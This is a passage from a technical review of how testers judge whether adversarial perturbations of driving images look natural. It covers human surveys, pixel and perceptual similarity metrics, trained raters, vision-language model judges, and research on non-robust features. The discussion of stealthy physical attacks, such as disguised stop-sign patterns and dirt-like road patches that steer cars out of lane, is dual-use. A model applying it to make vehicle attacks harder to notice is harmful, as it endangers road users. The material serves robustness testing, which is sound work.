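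The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Observers | Images | Question | Results for unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 126 | Rendered cars | Natural and beautiful? (1 to 5) | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues | 130 | Photographs of objects | Natural and realistic? (yes or no) | No |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 106 | Rendered cars | Natural? (1 to 10) | No |
| Irshad and colleagues | 32 | Traffic signs | Realistic? (1 to 5) | Yes |

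In all four studies, the participants knew they were supposed to judge how each picture looked, and none of them were driving. Their position was more like that of an inspector or an engineer reviewing footage than that of a driver.

### What car owners made of two attacks

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, came closer to measuring what drivers would think. They surveyed 100 American car owners online about two attacks. One was a stop sign with a pattern that hides it from object detectors. The other was a patch from Sato and colleagues’ *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) that looks like dirt on the road and causes a lane-keeping system to steer the car out of its lane.

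Participants first saw a clean and an attacked image of each scene, without being told that any had been altered. On a seven-point scale, they rated how strongly they agreed that the image showed a stop sign, or that it showed the lane lines clearly. They rated the attacked images much lower. This is evidence that the alterations were visible, but the ratings measured whether people could recognise the sign and the lane lines, not whether they noticed anything out of place. The two road images also differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck.

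Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, about 11 seconds long. In the first, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. In the second, the car reached the dirty patch, swerved left and hit an oncoming truck. Afterwards, participants described what they thought had happened.

Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, only three explicitly mentioned that something was wrong with the sign. Most said the car had stopped at it. All 57 had seen an image of an altered stop sign a few minutes earlier and had given it lower ratings than a clean one. Many may have missed the alteration because the sign was small in the video, as the researchers acknowledge. Others may have seen it and not thought it worth mentioning, since nobody asked them directly.

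The other video showed an obvious crash. Of the 43 people who watched it, 24 mentioned the condition of the road, and several thought the patch was ice or water. Participants in both groups tended not to believe that anyone had caused the situation deliberately.

The dirty-road results are evidence against the premise that people who notice something out of place will want someone to act on it. Participants saw a mark on the road and watched it cause a car crash, yet many attributed the crash to bad weather or a software error. A visible patch can stay on the road if people have an innocent explanation for it. That explanation might not protect the attacker for long, though, because people also report ice and dirt that they think are dangerous.

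When the survey asked how well an AI would cope, participants on average leaned towards believing that it would handle the attacked images, especially the dirty road. Similarly, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022), participants in that study had more faith than expected in an AI's ability to identify a malicious stop sign. In related work by Garcia, Chen and colleagues, participants saw ordinary road signs, signs with two kinds of attack and signs with scrambled pixels, and rated the AI as less capable than themselves. People can evidently trust an AI too much even when they consider it less capable than themselves. A driver who sees a strange sign but expects the car to read it correctly has no reason to intervene.

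### Testing people who are driving

Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers would probably miss such attacks on the road or think the marks didn't matter. An online survey can't establish this, but it is a reasonable guess. They recommended using a driving simulator in future work.

In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues have since used a simulator to study whether explanations make drivers more aware of attacks and better at taking over from a car that drives itself but may ask for help. This is useful for designing warnings, but measuring noticeability in normal traffic also requires drivers who have received no explanation, because a warning changes how likely a driver is to notice a perturbation.

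A study could measure noticeability by having people drive a simulated route past a single altered billboard, then stopping the drive and asking whether anything looked out of place. A second group would drive past an ordinary billboard and answer the same question. The hit rate from the first group and the false-alarm rate from the second would give d′.

Such an experiment can get only one unprepared answer from each participant, because a driver who has heard the question knows what to look for. The 126 participants in PAN gave 40,320 ratings, but the same number of drivers would give only 126 answers, divided between two groups.

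Small samples make it hard to show that few people notice an attack. Suppose that none of n drivers notices it. The highest noticeability N that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − N)ⁿ = 0.05, so N ≈ 3/n

A tester would need about 60 drivers, none of whom noticed the attack, to support a claim that fewer than 5% of drivers notice it, and about 300 such drivers to support a claim of fewer than 1%. Even if only the three people who mentioned the stop sign noticed it, 3 out of 57 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%.

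A driver may notice a strange billboard and forget it before the drive ends, so asking afterwards will miss some people who noticed it. Asking drivers to press a button whenever they see something odd would avoid this, but it would also tell them to look for odd things.

A tester whose concern is that an engineer will find the attack in recorded footage doesn't need a simulator. A study that warns participants and shows them still images with no time limit is fairly close to the engineer's task, provided it includes unaltered images. The design that Irshad and colleagues used would suit this purpose if naturally damaged signs were added. It is much less useful for predicting what a driver would notice when passing the same sign at 30 miles an hour.

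## Image metrics and trained models as substitutes for human judges

A program that searches for a natural perturbation may try thousands of candidates, far more than drivers could review. Testers therefore use a formula or a trained network to estimate how people would judge each image. Most formulas compare the altered image with the original, while some networks score the altered image alone.

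### Pixel norms and structural similarity

Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one for each of N pixel values. The two most common pixel norms are

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) and ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

The limit of 8/255 in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests applies to the second. The mean squared error (MSE) is ‖δ‖₂²/N. PSNR, another common measure, expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale.

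Pixel norms ignore how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, so they can be poor measures of what people notice. For example, a picture of railings might have upright bars four pixels wide that alternate between a dark grey of 50 and a light grey of 200. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes a quarter of the pixels by 150 levels, which gives a mean squared error (MSE) of ¼ × 150² = 5,625. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels has an MSE of 8² = 64. The shift's MSE is about 88 times higher, but hardly anyone would notice the shift, while some people would notice the noise.

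Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the two images one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high if the same places are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the program averages the scores over the whole picture. With the usual constants, the example works out as follows:

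| Change | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of ±8 on a plain sky | 64 | 0.48 |
| Noise of ±8 on the railings | 64 | 0.99 |
| Railings brightened by 15 levels | 225 | 0.99 |
| Railings shifted by one pixel | 5,625 | 0.50 |

SSIM improves on the MSE by giving a low score to noise on the sky, where it is easy to see, and a high score to the same noise among the bars, which hide it. But SSIM still scores the shift as a serious change.

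### Learned features and visual information

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the activations inside it:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₕᵥ − bₗₕᵥ)‖²

In this formula, aₗₕᵥ and bₗₕᵥ are the two images' activations in layer l at position (h, v), scaled to length 1, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width. ⊙ means each activation gets its own weight from the list wₗ. The designers fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original. A higher LPIPS means a bigger difference. LPIPS should tolerate a small shift better than SSIM does, because the later layers respond to patterns more than to their exact positions.

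Visual information fidelity, or VIF, estimates how much of the information that a person could get from the original survives in the altered image. It splits both images into bands of coarse and fine detail. It then models the alteration as fading by a factor g plus random noise of variance σᵥ², and the limits of human vision as more noise, of variance σₙ². If σ² is the variance of the original's detail, a simplified version is

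VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²σ²/(σᵥ² + σₙ²)) / Σ log₂(1 + σ²/σₙ²)

with both sums running over all bands and positions. Suppose σ² is 15 and σₙ² is 1 everywhere. The original then provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits at each position. Added noise of variance 4 reduces this to log₂(1 + 15/5) = 2 bits, so VIF is 0.5. An unchanged image scores 1, and one with improved contrast can score higher. The model suits blur, noise and changes of contrast, but it is a poor description of a patch that replaces one picture with another.

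### The missing original

All four measures need the original image, lined up pixel by pixel with the altered one. In a simulator, a tester can render the scene twice. On a road, the tester would have to photograph the same lorry with and without the patch, from the same place and in the same light. An inspector who comes across a strange billboard has no original to compare it with.

Even with a perfect reference, these measures show only how much an image has changed. If a billboard owner replaces one ordinary advertisement with another, they all register a large difference, but no passer-by thinks anything is out of place. The measures are closer to the test of whether two images are indistinguishable than to the noticeability criterion.

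Li, Zhang and colleagues compared several measures with people's ratings of the camouflaged cars in PAN. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure orders the images as the ratings do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. SSIM reached 0.46, PSNR 0.36 and LPIPS about 0.10. E-LPIPS, a variant of LPIPS that first applies random transformations to the images, reached about 0.40.

The researchers then collected ratings for 504 real photographs. The correlation fell to −0.27 for LPIPS and −0.38 for E-LPIPS, so neither measure is reliable for both sets. SSIM did better, at 0.36. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that patterns designed to fool networks may also corrupt the features that LPIPS compares. They advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, but consider SSIM the best existing measure if nothing else is available.

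### How much change people can tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used VIF to write requirements for vision software. Their rule is that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the software's either. They define the visual change between an original x and an altered image x′ as

Δ = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

and set it to 0 if the alteration improves the picture or if a separate formula rates it as too faint to see.

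The researchers then measured how much change people could tolerate. About 2,000 people online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight alterations, such as frost, blur and noise, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per picture. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84. A second limit, 0.91 for frost, marks the point at which people's labels for the altered pictures stopped matching their labels for the originals. The first limit gives a requirement that a program can check:

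accuracy on frosted images with Δ ≤ 0.84 must be at least the accuracy on the originals

The standard is whether people can still do the task, not whether they notice the change. At Δ = 0.84, VIF is only 0.16, and anyone would notice the frost. The limit is therefore a test of image validity, and using it to test noticeability would allow changes that everyone can see.

The limits also differ widely between alterations. The accuracy limit was 0.98 for defocus blur but 0.48 for random changes of colour. For frost, it fell to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues used the low-resolution pictures in CIFAR-10. Pictures with the same VIF score can therefore be easy or hard, so a tester needs new human data for each kind of alteration and each kind of image.

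None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones correctly, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass at that standard deviation, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would require an accuracy above 100%. The failures of some CIFAR-10 networks are more convincing, because their accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points.

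### Combining measures and asking about doubtful cases

Since no single measure works everywhere, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined 13 of them, including MSE, SSIM, VIF and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their program, HiL-TV, sorts pairs of original and altered images into valid and invalid:

1. People label some of the pairs, and the program trains a classifier on the 13 scores for each pair instead of on the images.
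2. The classifier predicts a label for every remaining pair, and the program keeps the predictions that exceed a chosen level of confidence.
3. A person labels a small random sample of the doubtful pairs.
4. The program retrains the classifier and repeats the process from step 2 until every pair has a label.

HiL-TV averaged 97.0% accuracy on two datasets. One contains 6,493 pairs made by using an image generator to add rain, fog or snow to photographs of power-grid equipment on utility poles in South Korea. The other contains 1,574 pairs from Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

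Neither dataset comes from driving. The first shows the kind of weather cars drive in, but people used its images to look for damaged equipment. The second includes cars, but as single objects in 32 × 32 pixel images, which have about a twentieth as many pixels as von Stein's simulated frames. Neither dataset contains adversarial patches.

"Valid" also meant different things in the two datasets. The people who labelled the power-grid images rejected those with unnatural lighting or objects that the generator had invented, which is fairly close to judging whether an image looks realistic. A CIFAR-10 pair counted as valid if most people gave both pictures the same label. VIF correlated with validity at 0.70 for the power-grid images but only 0.15 for CIFAR-10.

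The accuracy figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. Ghobari and colleagues removed the power-grid pairs on which their two labellers disagreed, about 13% of the set, and these were presumably among the hardest. They also simulated the person in step 3 by looking up the existing label, so this person never made a mistake and every error was in a pair that the program labelled. In one set of trials, the method needed hand labels for 19.5% of the power-grid pairs and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 pairs to reach 96% accuracy. This implies error rates of about 5% and 8% among the pairs that the program labelled.

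### A network trained on ratings and gaze

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on PAN to predict naturalness ratings without a reference image. They call it Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) because it learns from both the ratings and the eye-tracking data.

DPA first turns an image x into a list of features f(x). It also learns a typical list zₖ for each rating k from 1 to 5. It compares the image with all five and converts the similarities into probabilities:

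pₖ = exp(cos(f(x), zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), zⱼ))

The predicted score is the average rating under these probabilities, Σ k·pₖ. The researchers chose this design because participants said in interviews that they often hesitated between two ratings. Training reduces three errors together: the error in the average score, the mismatch between p and the distribution of ratings people gave, and the mismatch between the parts of the image that influence the network and the parts people looked at. The researchers included the third error because ordinary networks often based their scores on irrelevant background.

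The rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.750 for DPA's scores and 0.725 for those of the best competing model trained on the same data, a gain of 3.42%. For the real photographs, Li, Zhang and colleagues claim a gain of 11.02% in their introduction, but the correlations in their results are 0.428 against 0.395, a gain of 8.40%.

Both gains are small. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, DPA would order two randomly chosen PAN images the same way as the raters about 78% of the time, and the best rival would do so about 77% of the time. For the photographs, the figures would be about 65% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching from rendered cars to photographs lowers accuracy far more than DPA's design raises it.

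The human ratings used for training mattered much more than the network's design. ResNet50, an ordinary network, had a correlation of 0.11 when trained on a general image-quality dataset and 0.69 when trained on PAN. A tester who wants an automatic rater for billboards should therefore probably start by collecting human ratings of billboards.

DPA is a neural network, so a tester who uses it to guide a search for natural perturbations may find images that it wrongly rates as natural. New human ratings of the final images would show whether this had happened.

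### Text-image similarity

CLIP is a network trained on pictures and their captions. It turns a picture and a text into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists indicates how well the text describes the picture. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) used CLIP to score the naturalness of T-shirt patches that hide the wearer from person detectors. GPT-4o, a model that reads images and text, described the reference picture from which each patch started. The naturalness score was the CLIP similarity between that description and the finished patch.

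The similarity score does fall when the image on the patch degrades. A second round of optimisation raised the attack's success rate against one detector from 75.5% to 79.1% and lowered the similarity from 77.6% to 69.4%. But the score measures whether the patch still shows its subject, such as a dog, and GPT-4o never judges the patch itself. A patch could therefore score well even if the dog were garish or printed somewhere nobody would expect one.

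### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in words, so a tester can ask it whether a picture looks real. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, using 200 images of each kind. Each model had to describe the scene, list signs of realism, answer yes or no, and state its confidence. The researchers did not tell the models how they had made the images.

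| Images | Called realistic by InternVL3-8B | Called realistic by Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered driving images | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Scenes regenerated with misleading shadows or wet roads | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel noise | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Roadside patch | 8.5% | 0% |

The models ranked the four kinds of image in the same order but often disagreed about individual images. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.12 and 0.18. Wang, Song and colleagues point out that κ can be misleadingly low when nearly every image gets the same verdict. That is a reasonable explanation for the unaltered images but not for pixel noise, where the verdicts were more evenly split. Two judges deciding independently at those rates would agree on 49% of the pixel-noise images, and a κ of 0.18 would correspond to only 58% agreement.

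The question put to the models also differs from the one in the noticeability criterion. The models described the patch as random noise or "digital corruption", a reasonable description of a block of coloured pixels in a file. A driver who passed the same pattern on a real billboard would know it was physically there, and might take it for modern art.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on a similar task. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged car-camera pictures to which six programs had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. Claude accepted 76% of the edited pictures, GPT-4o 72% and Gemini 44%. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from κ = 0.37 to κ = 0.69.

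The models also rejected some real bad weather, accepting 93.3% of genuine rain pictures and 91.7% of genuine snow pictures. Two of the programs scored 92.5% for artificial snow, higher than the figure for genuine snow. Ruck and colleagues suggest that the artificial weather may have been more dramatic than a light shower or a thin layer of snow. They recommend using the scores only to rank methods, and the ranking of the best four programs stayed the same whichever judges they included.

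Rankings are less dependable when methods have similar scores. In *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all rated one program for editing driving scenes far above two others at following instructions about appearance, with scores of around 80% against 40% to 46%. But Claude ranked those two in the opposite order from GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Checking the judges against people

Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people, since models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. Ruck and colleagues cite a survey of general image editing in which scores from such models correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94. They warn that this correlation may not hold for weather in driving scenes, and neither they nor Wang, Song and colleagues compared their models' outputs with human judgments.

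Models may be less reliable judges of artificial images than of real ones. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) had models fill in a list of attributes for 50 real photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes of streets, and their agreement scores were lower on the synthetic scenes. The models were not asked to judge naturalness, but the result is relevant because a tester would mostly use such judges on altered or synthetic images.

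People can judge driving scenes fairly consistently if the question is clear. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) had people rate 250 synthetic driving images without knowing which were real. The average realism score was 4.31 out of 5, and agreement between raters was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, reviewers had already removed the worst images, and PAN's raters agreed far less about camouflaged cars, so a model judge needs checking on the kind of perturbation the tester plans to use. *WorldLens* (2025) still had people rate the realism of generated driving videos, on the view that quantitative measures could not fully capture it.

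A tester could easily use PAN to test a vision-language model on attacks by asking the model to rate each car and computing the rank correlation between its ratings and people's scores. SSIM's correlation of 0.46 would be a minimum to beat, and DPA's 0.75 would be a harder target because DPA was trained on PAN.

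## Why the two criteria diverge

An out-of-distribution detector and a network trained on human ratings, such as DPA, could both work perfectly and still give the same image opposite scores. The disagreement comes partly from the criteria themselves and partly from the tools testers use to measure them.

### Four perturbations, one for each combination

A perturbation can lie inside or outside the training distribution, and people can be likely or unlikely to notice it. These are driving examples of the four combinations:

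| | Unlikely to be noticed | Likely to be noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training distribution | The camera points one degree further to the left | A stop sign hangs from a motorway bridge |
| Outside the training distribution | An ordinary local advertisement appears in a region the data never covered | A billboard shows a grid of optimised coloured squares |

Classifying a perturbation under either criterion depends on assumptions. In a frame 192 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, turning the camera by one degree moves everything sideways by about three pixels. DAVE-2's training set included rotated views, and even without them a car's heading varies by a degree or so as it drives, so the turned view is very probably inside the training distribution. Mounting the camera half a metre lower might put the view outside it. Nobody on the road sees the camera's image, so only an engineer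 who compared old and new footage could notice the turn.

The stop sign on the bridge, like the one on the billboard, is inside the distribution under the features definition but outside it under the context definition. A tester who uses the context definition should therefore find fewer perturbations of this kind, because context is a large part of what people judge. Some would remain, such as coloured patches that engineers had added to the training set to make the network robust to them. The bridge example also assumes that drivers know motorways have no stop signs.

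Suppose all the training images come from California, and a tester puts an ordinary Japanese advertisement on a billboard near Kyoto. Local drivers would have no reason to find it odd. But the frame was outside the training distribution before the tester changed the billboard, because traffic keeps left and the signs and road markings differ. The context definition doesn't help, because the training data contain no such scenes from which to estimate how probable the advertisement is. To find out whether the advertisement itself is unusual, the tester would have to compare the detector's scores for the original and altered frames.

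The coloured squares are outside the distribution if the training set contains no such patches, and people notice them if they look at the billboard and don't mistake the pattern for modern art. A detector that averages over the whole frame may accept the image because the patch is small. That would be the detector's mistake, and the criteria wouldn't have diverged.

### A data set and a person's experience

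The Japanese billboard shows the simplest reason the two criteria diverge. The training-distribution criterion compares an image with a fixed collection of recordings, while a person compares it with the roads, signs and pictures they have seen over years. Neither set of images includes all of the other. For example, the network trained in the BeamNG simulator has processed rendered roads but no photographs.

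A change of camera can make the two criteria diverge even when nothing on the road has changed. Von Stein cites Waymo's switch from a rolling shutter, which records a frame line by line and makes fast-moving objects lean, to a global shutter, which records the whole frame at once. The new images look more normal to people but lack the distortion in the old data. Argo raised the resolution on one set of cameras and lowered it on another. People would hardly notice a moderate change in resolution, but von Stein gives examples in which such changes altered a network's steering.

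Engineers can narrow this gap by recording more data. Once the training set includes Japanese roads, the billboard near Kyoto is within the training distribution. But engineers can't close the gap completely, because people also differ in what they notice. A tourist might stare at an advertisement that a resident no longer notices.

### Patterns that people do not see

Networks and people can also learn different things from the same pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see or make sense of. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

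E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst change δ from a set Δ of allowed changes:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps the network on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice.

To test whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong:

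1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training image, they chose another class as a target and added a small perturbation that made the classifier output that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the result might be a picture of a dog labelled "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

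If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats. Its accuracy on the ordinary test images was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class given one fixed wrong target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

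Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most striking, because everything a person could see in those images was paired with the wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon". A faint texture that predicts "cat" is as useful for classification as a pair of ears, and only people regard the ears as real and the texture as a trick. If driving networks learn in the same way, a perturbation that people don't notice can change the steering a great deal.

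It's less obvious whether such a perturbation is inside the training distribution. The patterns come from the training data, so the features definition would accept the image if the program that lists features could detect them. But a pattern associated with cats over a picture of a dog is a very improbable combination, so the image is outside under the density definition. Stutz and colleagues also found that pixel noise points almost directly away from the manifold, so the image is outside under the manifold definition too.

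### Later challenges to the experiment

Other researchers soon proposed different explanations for these accuracies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that the perturbations can carry a little visible information about the target class. This information could explain some of the accuracy with random targets, but it can't easily explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible content is tied to the wrong class.

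Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. He trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 CIFAR-10 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on only those images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this information is the set of features the first network uses, as they had originally claimed. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and a second network could learn from that mistake that green suggests "frog". Their reply is reasonable, but Wallace's result still shows that a network can learn from mislabelled images that have no hidden patterns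 added to them.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most serious challenge to the broad reading of the theory, that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations of the same size. When he repeated the experiment with fixed wrong targets, training on the new perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary perturbations. So some perturbations exploit patterns in the data, and others exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never made the broader claim.

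Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They first repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%, the second well below the original 43.7%. They then attacked a classifier and checked whether each successful perturbation also changed the average output of four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If that output changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes, the perturbation was probably a quirk of the attacked network.

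| Largest change to any pixel value | Successful perturbations that barely affected the other networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At 8/255, the limit in Bouzidi and colleagues' driving tests, nearly all the perturbations seem to have exploited patterns in the data. The weakest perturbations, which are the hardest for people to see, mostly did not. If driving networks behave like this classifier, a tester who makes pixel noise fainter to meet the noticeability criterion will also make the noise less likely to consist of patterns found in the training data.

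It is also doubtful that the hidden patterns carry much information about the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways, including three that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured a simple classifier's accuracy using what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy when the network had learned from ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, the share was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They call the non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of training. Autoencoders of the kind used in DAIV and SelfOracle weren't among the methods tested, but they also learn by reproducing images without labels. A detector may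 therefore fail to represent the patterns the driving network relies on.

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and the small effects add up to a large one. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally made the network easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could estimate overlap only indirectly and couldn't control it. They attribute the mislabelled-data result to overlapping combinations of useful features in the perturbations.

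The two accounts are compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as a complement to earlier explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two directly, reporting that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On either account, the network responds to patterns people can't see, so noticeability is a poor guide to strength. None of these experiments used a driving network, so it is unknown how much of a steering network's output depends on such patterns.

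### Five test generators, two detectors and 220 people

A person who looks at a picture tries to work out what it shows, while a slightly grey background may add more to a detector's reconstruction error than a missing object does. Riccio and Tonella measured how often the two approaches agree. They used five programs that generate test images, each of which works differently:

- **DeepXplore** brightens or darkens the whole picture, or adds small patches of random or altered pixels.
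- **DLFuzz** adds faint noise.
- **Sinvad** changes one number at a time in an image generator's latent code.
- **Feature Perturbations**, Dunn and colleagues' method, changes the activations inside a generator.
- **DeepJanus** converts a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and turns the drawing back into pixels.

The programs generated images to fool classifiers of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each program produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella scored all 1,080 images with DAIV and SelfOracle, whose autoencoders they trained on the classifiers' training data. They also recruited 220 people online. Two people labeled each image, choosing either what it showed or an option such as "not a handwritten digit" if it didn't belong. Riccio and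 Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed, which left 914.

Added up over the generators, the counts are as follows:

| Images | Detector | Both accept | Only the detector accepts | Only people accept | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DAIV | 321 | 19 | 138 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | SelfOracle | 399 | 19 | 60 | 0 |
| House numbers | DAIV | 218 | 30 | 78 | 40 |
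| House numbers | SelfOracle | 249 | 41 | 47 | 29 |
| ImageNet | DAIV | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | SelfOracle | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Riccio and Tonella report 78% agreement between detectors and people and call it a good match. That figure averages over tasks and generators of different sizes. Over all 914 images, DAIV matched people's judgments on 70% and SelfOracle on 81%. But people accepted 819 of them, so a program that accepted every image would have matched their judgments on 90%.

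The detectors' rejections were particularly uninformative. DAIV rejected 256 images, but people accepted 216 of them. People rejected 25 of the handwritten digits and ImageNet pictures, and both detectors accepted all 25. These totals depend on the mix of generators, and the accept-everything program would have looked worse on a set with more unrecognisable images. Still, the counts give little reason to use either detector in place of human judges.

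Agreement with people was lowest on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Of the 93 on which the two people agreed, DAIV rejected 65 that they accepted and accepted 18 that they rejected. DAIV agreed with them on the other 10 (11%), accepting all of them. SelfOracle agreed with people on 16%. Every digit in the training data has a black background, which DeepXplore often lightened. People can still easily read a digit on a lighter background, but the change affects most of the pixels the autoencoder has to reproduce. DeepXplore also made some digits almost entirely black or white. The paper doesn't identify the 18 images that only DAIV accepted, but a nearly black image would be unreadable to people and easy for this autoencoder to reproduce.

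On ImageNet the detectors made the opposite mistake and accepted all 80 pictures. The two people agreed on 10 of Sinvad's 20 pictures, and rejected 4 of those 10 because they showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. Each element resembled something in the training data, and the autoencoders had learned so many edges and textures from ImageNet that they could rebuild almost anything. Four images are very few, but the detectors accepted all 80, which suggests they couldn't tell good pictures from bad ones on this task. Road scenes vary more than handwritten digits and less than ImageNet, so a detector for driving images could make either mistake.

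Some of the disagreement has causes other than a conflict between pixels and meaning. DeepJanus turned the colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white drawings. People recognised 46 of the 76 on which they agreed, and both detectors rejected all 46. The detectors correctly rejected these drawings, which looked nothing like the training data, but people could read them because they had seen digits in many other forms. As with the Japanese billboard, people and the detectors had different references. Of 99 handwritten digits from DLFuzz, DAIV rejected 59, while SelfOracle and people accepted all of them. The two detectors' autoencoders had very similar architectures, so this gap has more to do with how the researchers trained the autoencoders and set the thresholds than with the criterion.

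An image can also pass both tests and still be useless. The detectors accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images and people accepted 90%, but only 9% of the images people accepted still showed the original digit. In most cases, the classifier's output counted as an error only because the generator had changed the digit.

All three tasks involved classification, and nobody in the study had to steer by the images. Participants also judged whether the images were recognisable, not whether anything looked out of place.

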